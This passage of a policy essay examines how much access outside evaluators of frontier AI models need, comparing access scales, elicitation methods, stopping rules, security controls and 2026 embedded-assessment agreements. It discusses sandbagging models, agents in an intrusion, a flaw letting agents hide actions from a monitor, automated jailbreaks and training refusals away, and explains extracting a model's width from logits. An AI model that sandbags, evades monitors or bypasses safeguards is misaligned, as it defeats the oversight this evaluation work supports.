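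Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, also wanted the regulation to state that the Commission's access covers versions of a model from before the developer applied its safety mitigations, but Article 2 doesn't mention such versions. The Commission can probably still get a helpful-only model if one exists, since employees are likely to use it and refusals could hinder a capability evaluation. It is much less clear whether the Commission could order a developer to make one. AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' levels, is more explicit on this point than the law.

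Uuk's case for access to weights relies partly on METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would have required access to the model's internal reasoning. If that means the written chain of thought, AL1 would already provide it, and the example would not show a need for access to weights. The experiments in which fine-tuning exposed sandbagging models are better support for deeper access.

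The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record its tests, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the developer could see what the testers were trying and adapt the model to it. But an evaluator testing the developer's monitoring needs the monitors and their logs switched on. The Commission's staff would have to decide in advance whether they were testing the model or the monitoring, and might need separate sessions for each.

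### Starting from the purpose or the conclusion

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, instead sets minimum operating conditions in its AEF-1 standard (2025). One of these, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard recommends that evaluators get system prompts, information about training, the developer's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), its independence rules forbid payment that depends on the results and require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

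A rule like this adapts to the test. For example, an evaluator checking whether customers can jailbreak a product doesn't necessarily need gradients. But somebody has to decide what access is sufficient, and the developer controls the access. AEF-1 gives some specific guidance, though it may be too narrow in places. Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. That makes sense for measuring what users could do, but it doesn't support an evaluator who wants to look for sandbagging by fine-tuning a model that customers can't fine-tune. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that this evaluator may need fine-tuning access most.

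Brundage and colleagues instead start with how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a whole company, including its internal use of AI and its decision-making. Charnock and colleagues' scale is for evaluations of a particular model.

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Prompting several versions of a model, chain of thought, scores for possible next tokens, classifiers the auditor can switch off, some documents and interviews | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
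| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, some training data, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in anything not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
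| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had never thought of |

Access is only one part of these levels. At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, while at AAL-2 they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed, which they can do by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release, but their scale doesn't include this check, so an evaluator could have AL3 access to a version that no customer ever uses.

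Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

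The two scales are easy to confuse because both came out in January 2026, both start at 1, and Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers. But AL3 and AAL-3 are very different. An evaluator could have full AL3 access for five weeks, while AAL-3 requires an engagement that lasts several years and covers the whole company.

These schemes define even "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues' AAL-1 is black-box access that includes logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access. A "black-box" tester under AAL-1 could therefore calculate the probability of a rare output, while a tester under Charnock and colleagues' AL1 could only estimate it by sampling.

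### What one number leaves out

AL1's "black-box" label would mislead most people who saw it in a press report, because AL1 includes helpful-only models and the ability to turn off the classifiers, which no customer gets. Someone testing from a public account has far less access than AL1, and the scale has no number for that level of access. Charnock and colleagues include "no external access before deployment" in their wider classification, but they start numbering above it.

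Several well-known evaluations would also fall below the scale because they were too short. AL1 requires at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as allowing "minimal time", too little to rerun tests or design new ones, but elsewhere in the paper they give 20 days as an example of a longer period that makes thorough testing possible. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't reach AL1, however good their access to the model was.

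Another weakness of the time row is that the number of days is meaningful only alongside the kind of work the testers did. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier developer appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, yet the government institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers over about a year. Both may be true, since the institutes were testing safeguards over a long collaboration and Charnock and colleagues had evaluations of dangerous capabilities in mind. A year of occasional access to prototypes is hard to compare with four weeks of full-time work on a finished model.

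Infrastructure access is scattered across the AL levels. AL2 includes classifier responses, and AL3 includes direct testing of the classifiers and the rules on employees' access. No level includes the logs of a deployed product, the alerts its monitors raise or the records of how staff responded to them. Brundage and colleagues do better, because their AAL-2 includes samples of training and testing logs, information on past incidents and records of how staff escalated problems. The European regulation explicitly names hosting infrastructure. An evaluator who wants to test monitoring can therefore find the right access defined in an audit framework or a law, but not in the AL scale.

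The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place at a single numbered access level because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had a large collection of OpenAI's internal records but no access to gradients.

| What the investigators had | Nearest level |
|---|---|
| No way to question the model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents | Below AL1 |
| About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, which OpenAI had selected | Close to AL3 |
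| Six days on OpenAI's premises | Below AL1 |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents | Not on the scale |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Not on the scale |

Each level requires everything in the levels below it, so the investigation as a whole ranks below AL1, even though it produced an independent count of the agents involved and a new explanation of their motive. A team with the model's weights, activations and gradients but none of these records would have scored AL3 for model access and couldn't have produced that count. Charnock and colleagues didn't design their scale for incident investigations, but the same problem would arise in an ordinary evaluation if a tester had excellent documents and a weak interface, or full access to the model for only three days.

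A little arithmetic shows how much the number hides. Suppose an evaluator's model access and information can each fall below AL1 or reach AL1, AL2 or AL3. Time has only three possible results, because AL1 and AL2 share a minimum. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. If the weakest part decides the overall level, they divide like this:

| Overall level | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Below AL1 | 30 |
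| AL1 | 10 |
| AL2 | 7 |
| AL3 | 1 |

Some combinations are much more common than others, so these figures don't predict how real evaluations would score. But 30 very different arrangements would all get the lowest result, including one with white-box access, comprehensive information and 19 days. Using the strongest part to set the level would be worse, because a developer could claim AL3 by offering gradients for an afternoon. An average would let extra time make up for missing access, but Charnock and colleagues say the different aspects don't appear to be substitutes for each other.

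Charnock and colleagues say that companies needn't provide the same level of access in every respect, and they encourage people to choose individual items from their classification. Used that way, it is the most detailed guide of its kind to what an evaluator might ask for. The levels also work reasonably well as a minimum in a contract or policy, because "at least AL2" commits a developer to a specific list and prevents it from trading one item against another. They work badly as a description of a completed test. A profile would be better, such as "AL3 for model access, AL1 for information, five days, no production logs". It takes one more line than a single number and shows the reader which failures the tester had a chance of finding.

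## How should access be chosen for a given test?

A profile records what access a tester had, but someone first has to decide what access to request. Charnock and colleagues suggest basing the level on how risky the model is. AL1 may be enough for a minor update, AL2 suits a model with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 suits cases where the decision to release depends on the results. This is a sensible guide to how much effort a model deserves, but they leave the question of which permissions a particular test needs to future work. A permission that is essential to one test can ruin another, as when switching off the classifiers helps a test of the model's abilities but defeats a test of its safeguards.

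Testers can choose access better if they start from the claim that the test should support. They need little access to support an alarming claim, such as that outsiders can get past the safeguards, because one working attack from a public account proves it, whatever the tester couldn't see. A reassuring claim requires much more access, because the tester has to rule out the possibility that the attacks failed only for lack of tools, time or permission.

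### One model, three claims

In this invented example, a developer sells a closed model as a chatbot and through an API, and also uses it in-house as a coding agent. The developer is worried about break-ins to company networks and makes three claims: the model can't carry out a break-in by itself, outsiders can't get the product to help them with one, and the company would notice and stop one of its own agents if it tried. The numbers in the table are suggestions for this case.

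| Setting | "The model can't do it" | "Outsiders can't get its help" | "We would catch our own agents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Helpful-only | The one customers will get | The one staff use, which may be newer |
| Classifiers and monitors | Off | On, at production settings | On, with their logs open to the testers |
| Account bans | Off | Off during the search for attacks, on for the final runs | Not relevant |
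| Tools | Command line, browser, hacking software, subordinate agents | Whatever customers can connect | Whatever internal agents can use |
| Computation per task | 100 million tokens, or more if the score is still rising | What an attacker could buy | The same as in normal internal work |
| Attempts | 10 per task | Thousands in the search, then 50 final runs of each attack | 30 staged incidents |
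| Fine-tuning | Any data, any objective | Only if customers can do it, with the same filters | None |
| Information | The developer's best prompts, tools and earlier results | Classifier scores, safeguard design, known flaws | Logs, incident records, permissions, interviews with staff |
| Working days | 20, for a team with its tools ready | 20, and more when the safeguards change | 15 |

To test the claim about ability, the tester removes anything that might make a capable model fail. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, treats a helpful-only model without run-time safeguards as the minimum a developer should share with outside evaluators, and good fine-tuning as a bonus. Fine-tuning matters more if there is any suspicion of sandbagging, since it exposed a sandbagging model that the UK institute's blue team had been ready to deploy.

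Testers also need to see where the model failed. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A tester who controls the environment can start the model past that point to test this ability directly.

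To support the claim about outsiders, the test has to end on the product as customers get it, but it can start with deeper access. To save time, testers should search for attacks with bans switched off and with access to the classifier scores and the safeguard design. They should then run each finished attack from ordinary accounts, with bans switched on and no scores, against the version the developer will release. If none of 50 runs works, the 3/n rule puts that attack's success rate below about 6%.

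The final runs show what someone could do with a finished attack, but not whether an outsider could have developed it. To learn that, the developer needs a second team that has no inside information, starts from ordinary accounts and counts how many it loses. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government testers who asked a chatbot for help with anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Whether a criminal could do the same depends largely on how many of those prompts an account could send before it was shut down. Testers have fewer agreed practices for testing safeguards than for measuring ability. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves safeguard testing out of its best-practice document.

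Access to the model matters much less for the claim about the developer's own agents. The testers could tell an internal agent to scan a decoy server or use a planted password, then record whether a monitor raises an alert, whether anyone reads it and how long the agent keeps going. Most staff shouldn't know the test dates. If the company catches all 30 staged incidents, it probably misses fewer than 10% of incidents like those, though it may still miss other kinds.

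The testers should also choose which logs to read, because a developer can leave out important ones without meaning to. They need to talk to the people who handle alerts, too. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test run continue, and a better monitor would not have prevented that.

### Setting up elicitation

Most of the hard choices concern the claim about ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute's researchers follow. They establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They then work on the prompts, give the model tools and build a scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent over many steps. Along the way, they fix glaring failures and guard against test answers leaking into the experiment. They report what didn't help as well as what did, so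 that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. According to the institute, such elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

This protocol requires the developer to provide a model that doesn't refuse and to keep the same version throughout, because a baseline is useful only if the model doesn't change. The testers also need complete transcripts, because they can't tell from a score alone which failures to fix.

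METR (2024) sorts those failures into two kinds, though it calls its recommendations informed guesses. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or a model that gives up with most of its budget unspent. Testers should fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome these on a set of practice tasks, but leave uncorrected any that still occur in the final test. METR's list of spurious failures includes queues and usage limits that slow the agent down, so a developer can lower a model's score by giving testers a slow connection.

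Longer tasks need more computation. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

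Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect from these numbers. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with 10 attempts each would cost about $10,000.

Testers also have to decide how much feedback the model gets after a failed attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. This raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks for a result. The test should give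 the model about as much feedback as a real attacker could.

Testers with fine-tuning access should be able to choose the training method as well as the data. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. Training it on worked human answers could therefore fail to bring out its full ability. Testers who can reward results, however the model reaches them, don't have to know the best strategy in advance.

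METR hoped that a small team, once set up and experienced, could do this level of elicitation within a month. That is close to the European code's 20 business days, but a team that has to build its tools first will need longer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can partly make up for a short test by providing token probabilities, which reduce the number of samples needed. This probably does little for a team that is still debugging its scaffold.

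### When attackers can retrain the model

Refusals offer no protection once attackers can train them away. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with open weights, which anyone can download, retrain and run without OpenAI's classifiers or bans. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the release version scored about zero because it always refused. After OpenAI's researchers retrained the model, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

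Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, began by assuming that the attacker was a technically skilled group with good training infrastructure, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's general ability.

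For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions so that an agent with a browser could not look them up.

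The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests, which it led by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats. The training made little difference to hacking, and no version of gpt-oss got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

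The biology result is fairly convincing, because few attackers could match OpenAI's own training methods. The hacking result is weaker because, as Wallace and colleagues report, the model often guessed after giving up too soon, wasted time on slow commands and struggled with its tools. By METR's guidelines, some of these are spurious failures that a tester should fix before treating the score as a limit. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four points, but they acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can run it with a much better scaffold today.

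With open weights, whether outsiders can get past the safeguards hardly matters, so the safety argument must rest entirely on the claim about the model's ability. The developer can't withdraw or repair the model later, so testers need full fine-tuning rights before the release. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, since releasing it adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. They warn that this comparison isn't enough, because a series of releases, each adding little danger over the last, could still end with a dangerous model.

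A closed model needs similar testing if someone might steal its weights. METR's (2024) example protocol covers, among other threats, a thief who prompts or fine-tunes a stolen model. A developer that refuses fine-tuning access because customers can't fine-tune is relying on its security to prevent theft of the weights, and outside testers would need infrastructure access to check that security.

A public fine-tuning service requires two tests, because customers can retrain the model but the developer can still screen their data and filter the replies. Testers need to fine-tune the model without restrictions to find out what it could do, then use the public service with its filters on to find out how much of that a customer could get.

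### When to stop

A tester can stop early after an alarming result, such as the model breaking into a network, because the result already shows that the model can do it. If the model scores low, the tester needs a reason to think that more work wouldn't raise the score before stopping.

The score may have stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it:

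growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

By this measure, a score has plateaued when a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 percentage point. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, the score must have risen by less than about 0.3 points when the token budget last doubled. On short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are only lower limits on what the models can do.

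A flat score can mislead, however. A step limit may have stopped the agent before it ran out of tokens, or the model may need a different kind of help. On HealthBench, a medical test, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet letting them revise their answers raised the success rate by 14.2 points. A sandbagging model can produce a flat score at any budget. Scores can also be flat because every budget tested was too small for the model to succeed even once. For example, someone who counted only completed attacks on The Last Ones would have recorded zero at both 5 million and 10 million tokens.

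Rare successes cause a similar problem, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends an evaluation once the results settle, but applies a test five times stricter when the success rate appears to be below 1%. How the extra computation is spent also matters. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) split long hacking runs into stretches at each point where the agent's working text was condensed into a summary. Once an agent had stalled, it made no further progress in the same stretch 96.1% of the time with a DeepSeek model and 99.6% with a MiMo model. A tester should probably give a stuck agent a fresh start before concluding that it can't do the task.

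Testers can also stop once they have matched the strongest attacker they expect. UK AISI's protocol describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, specialist knowledge and computing resources, which a tester can turn into a budget and a list of tools. Developers don't always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks because the framework listed elicitation methods without connecting them to what any attacker might do.

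Matching a test's access to an attacker's requires a guess about the attacker's resources, and that guess goes out of date. In simulated network attacks, UK AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, without requiring technical skill from the operator. As tokens get cheaper, people with little money or expertise can afford attacks that once needed a rich sponsor. There are also many attackers, and they have months or years after a release to keep trying. A team that tests for 20 days may match any single attacker and still miss something that the many attackers find collectively.

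A safety margin can allow for some of this. A developer that would restrict a model scoring 50% on a test might instead restrict it at 35%. METR (2024) recommends a margin to cover later improvements, whether by the developer or by outsiders with stolen weights. Developers have good reason to expect such improvements, since *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

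Nobody knows how large the margin should be. METR's rough estimates come from agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and newer models gain more from extra computation. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which a 15-point margin would not cover. A margin is even less useful against sandbagging, because a sandbagging model's score can be much further below its true ability than ordinary improvements would suggest. METR also suggests asking a second team to try to beat the first team's result, which would base part of the margin on measurement instead of guesswork.

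In the network example, the testers could start with the budget of the strongest attacker they expect, increase it for as long as the score keeps rising, and then add a margin for later improvements. If their access ends before the score levels off, they can report what the model did but can't conclude that it is unable to do more.

### Do privileged tests exaggerate the danger?

Criminals don't get a helpful-only model, classifier scores and immunity from bans. A developer can fairly object that a failure which depends on all three may never happen outside the test, and that publishing it would frighten people for no reason.

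The best reply is to find the failure first and then assess separately whether an attacker could reach it. Testers can't judge how easy a failure is to reach until they have found it. Once they know about it, they can reassess it whenever a new jailbreak appears or the developer changes a classifier. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also argues for privileged access because testers will probably overlook some methods that attackers use, and an advantage such as fine-tuning can help make up for that. If a team with better means than any attacker fails, it is more believable that attackers would fail too.

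The gpt-oss study shows how the second step can work. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. A well-funded attacker looking for flaws in open-source software could make that many attempts in private. Against a live system, so many failures would probably give the attacker away, which makes the same ability less dangerous there.

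Finding a prompt that reproduces a failure can be as hard as finding the failure in the first place. Suppose testers alter a closed model's activations and get it to plan a break-in, then search for a prompt that has the same effect and don't find one. Their search is weak evidence that no such prompt exists, for the same reasons that a clean black-box test is weak evidence of safety, so the developer still can't say whether outsiders could cause the failure.

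In other cases, the testers have created the failure by training the model in skills it didn't have. This was a fair test of gpt-oss, because attackers could do the same training. But if a model is closed and its weights are secure, the result describes a model that no attacker will ever have, so it makes little sense to ask how an attacker might reach the failure.

The reply also holds only if there is time for both steps. A team that spends 18 of its 20 days on the bare model will learn little about the product. If the developer has to decide about release then, it may withhold a useful tool from network defenders because of a failure that only its own staff could trigger. When time is that short and the weights are well protected, it may be better to test the product first.

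The objection is weak when the weights are public or stolen, because attackers have nearly the same access as the testers. It also doesn't apply to the developer's own agents, which already run inside the company with permissions that outsiders lack.

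## What do developers risk by giving deep access, and what terms do they set?

A helpful-only model, a set of classifier scores or a staff account would be as useful to a criminal or a rival company as to a tester. Developers therefore attach conditions when they grant deep access. Some conditions protect secrets and barely affect the test, but others limit what the evaluator can find out or tell the public.

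### What a developer could lose

Theft of the weights would be the most serious loss, because the thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, but those who work inside the company can still learn its training methods and see results from unreleased models. AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take such knowledge to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA in October 2026.

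That fear is reasonable, because the same few organisations test models for several competing developers. METR, for example, has tested the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who has seen how one company solved a training problem will still know the solution when working with a competitor, so information could leak without anyone stealing it.

Attackers may also target the evaluator instead of the developer. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A stolen key to a helpful-only model would have been much more dangerous, because the thief could have asked for help with a biological weapon without being refused.

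Some leaks are harder to spot. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that the token probabilities a commercial model returns can reveal details of its design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

The length of h is called the model's width, and developers of closed models usually keep it secret. Suppose the width is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each prompt produces a list of 100,000 scores, but every list is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns of W. After a tester collects 4,000 independent lists, any further list is a combination of those, so counting the independent lists gives the width. Probabilities work almost as well as scores, because the logarithm of each probability is the score minus a constant for that prompt. The lists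 also reveal much of W. The developer would therefore have revealed part of the model's design through an ordinary testing tool, though a rival couldn't rebuild the model from its width and last layer alone.

Test results are sensitive too, since a good report on safeguards is in effect a list of working attacks. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Publishing the method before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse an agent. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods", which normally give a developer time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly.

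Deep access also takes up staff time. Staff have to create accounts, build interfaces and explain undocumented code, and the people who understand a model's training best are often busy training the next one. If a visitor needs an escort for 15 eight-hour days, escorting alone takes 120 staff hours.

Developers also have reason to be cautious because a candid assessor's report could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its new assessors, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

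The most systematic attempt to sort these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name seven:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, or rebuilding a model's abilities elsewhere
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
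- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The paper treats weaponization of the model as a possible result of the seven risks rather than a separate risk. Its Access–Risk Matrix sets those risks against six kinds of access, which range from sending queries to working with model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. Each risk gets an indicative severity rating for the kind of access involved. The paper also proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

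A matrix like this is useful because it replaces a general argument about whether access is too dangerous with a specific one. Suppose an evaluator wants to fine-tune a closed model to check for sandbagging. Manipulation is a concern because fine-tuning changes the model, but the developer can address it without refusing the request by providing a copy on its own servers and deleting it afterwards.

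The ratings reflect expert judgement, not a count of incidents. Hurel and colleagues developed them in three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts overall. Google supported the project and staff from AI developers took part, but so did evaluators, including the head of Apollo Research. The matrix covers only closed models and private evaluators, so it doesn't address access for regulators such as the European Commission.

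### What security measures cost the evaluator

Hurel and colleagues base their controls on established security principles, such as giving each person only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Such controls let developers reduce most of the risks without refusing access, but the evaluator usually loses something.

| Measure | What it protects | What the evaluator may lose |
|---|---|---|
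| Controlled interface | Weights and design details | Any test the interface doesn't support |
| Secure enclave | Weights, and the evaluator's own secret questions | The freedom to explore or change the test midway |
| On-site work on company devices | Code, documents and transcripts | Familiar tools, and help from colleagues elsewhere |
| Least-privilege account | Everything outside the agreed scope | The chance to follow an unexpected lead |
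| Fixed end date | Accounts and files left over from a test | The chance to recheck a result that the developer disputes |

How much an interface reveals depends on its design. If it returns the full list of scores, an attacker can work out a width of 4,000 with about 4,000 queries. If it returns only one probability per query, for a sentence the tester supplies, the attacker needs probabilities for about 4,000 tokens on each of about 4,000 prompts, or about 16 million queries. Forecasting rare failures from 900 prompts for each of 19 harmful sentences, much as Jones and colleagues did, takes about 17,000 queries. A cap of 100,000 would therefore allow the forecast but make the theft impractical. With only one probability per query, however, the tester couldn't run tests that need the full list, such as a search for harmful words that the model nearly chose.

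A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware that runs a program in protected memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and both can check which program is running before they start. Only the agreed result comes out. An enclave suits a finished set of questions, and it stops the developer from seeing the questions and training on them. It is awkward for elicitation, because each change to the prompts or tools could require another round of checks.

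OpenAI used stricter physical controls when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring. According to CNA's report, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. In return, they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. These terms seem reasonable for a test of one system, since the code would have been difficult to copy and the researchers still found flaws. They would be less suitable for an investigation that required private conversations with employees.

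A drawback of least-privilege accounts is that someone must decide in advance what the evaluator needs. In the Hugging Face inquiry, if the investigators' account had been limited to the first set of transcripts, their misreading of "PHASEONE" might have stayed in the published report. A narrow scope suits evaluators who are checking one known claim, but those looking for unknown failures can't say beforehand which files will matter.

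Evaluators have to protect secrets too. In February 2026, METR described how it sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The strictest level limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it, and only they can generate or read its replies. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which one it is. METR trains new staff with live mock questioning, and its guidance lists easy mistakes, such as letting a calendar entry appear on a meeting-room display or betting on a public prediction market about something seen at work. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model reveals information, because outsiders can work out the rest by elimination.

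METR also restricts what software its computers can run, limits most logins to approved devices and escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. These measures helped METR get a Type I certification under SOC 2, a common security standard. A Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, not how well they work over several months, so it gives developers only partial reassurance.

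These rules also affect what the public hears. METR's staff are allowed to point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that a company has nothing close to a certain level of capability, since a listener might infer something confidential. This limits informal discussion of unreleased models by the people who know most about them. Separating projects also limits what staff can learn from each other inside METR, because a colleague who has seen the same strange behaviour in another company's model may not have permission to read the transcript.

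### The agreements of October and November 2026

Evaluators used to have few rights to publish. METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. The summer test at OpenAI still had restrictive terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

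In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had done this with METR. It is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

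OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that interprets what happens inside them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's plans, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on what OpenAI may withhold. The table also uses UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* for METR's terms at Anthropic.

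| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant code, data, reasoning traces and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and safety documents |
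| People and duration | Six people, end date not stated | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, team size not stated |
| Funding | METR takes no payment for evaluations | Not stated | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only, and METR can dispute redactions in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
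| Approval before publication | Not needed | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, subject to redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and bars results on internal-only models |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff authorised by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |

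METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample model checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two organisations also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors but hadn't settled its scope.

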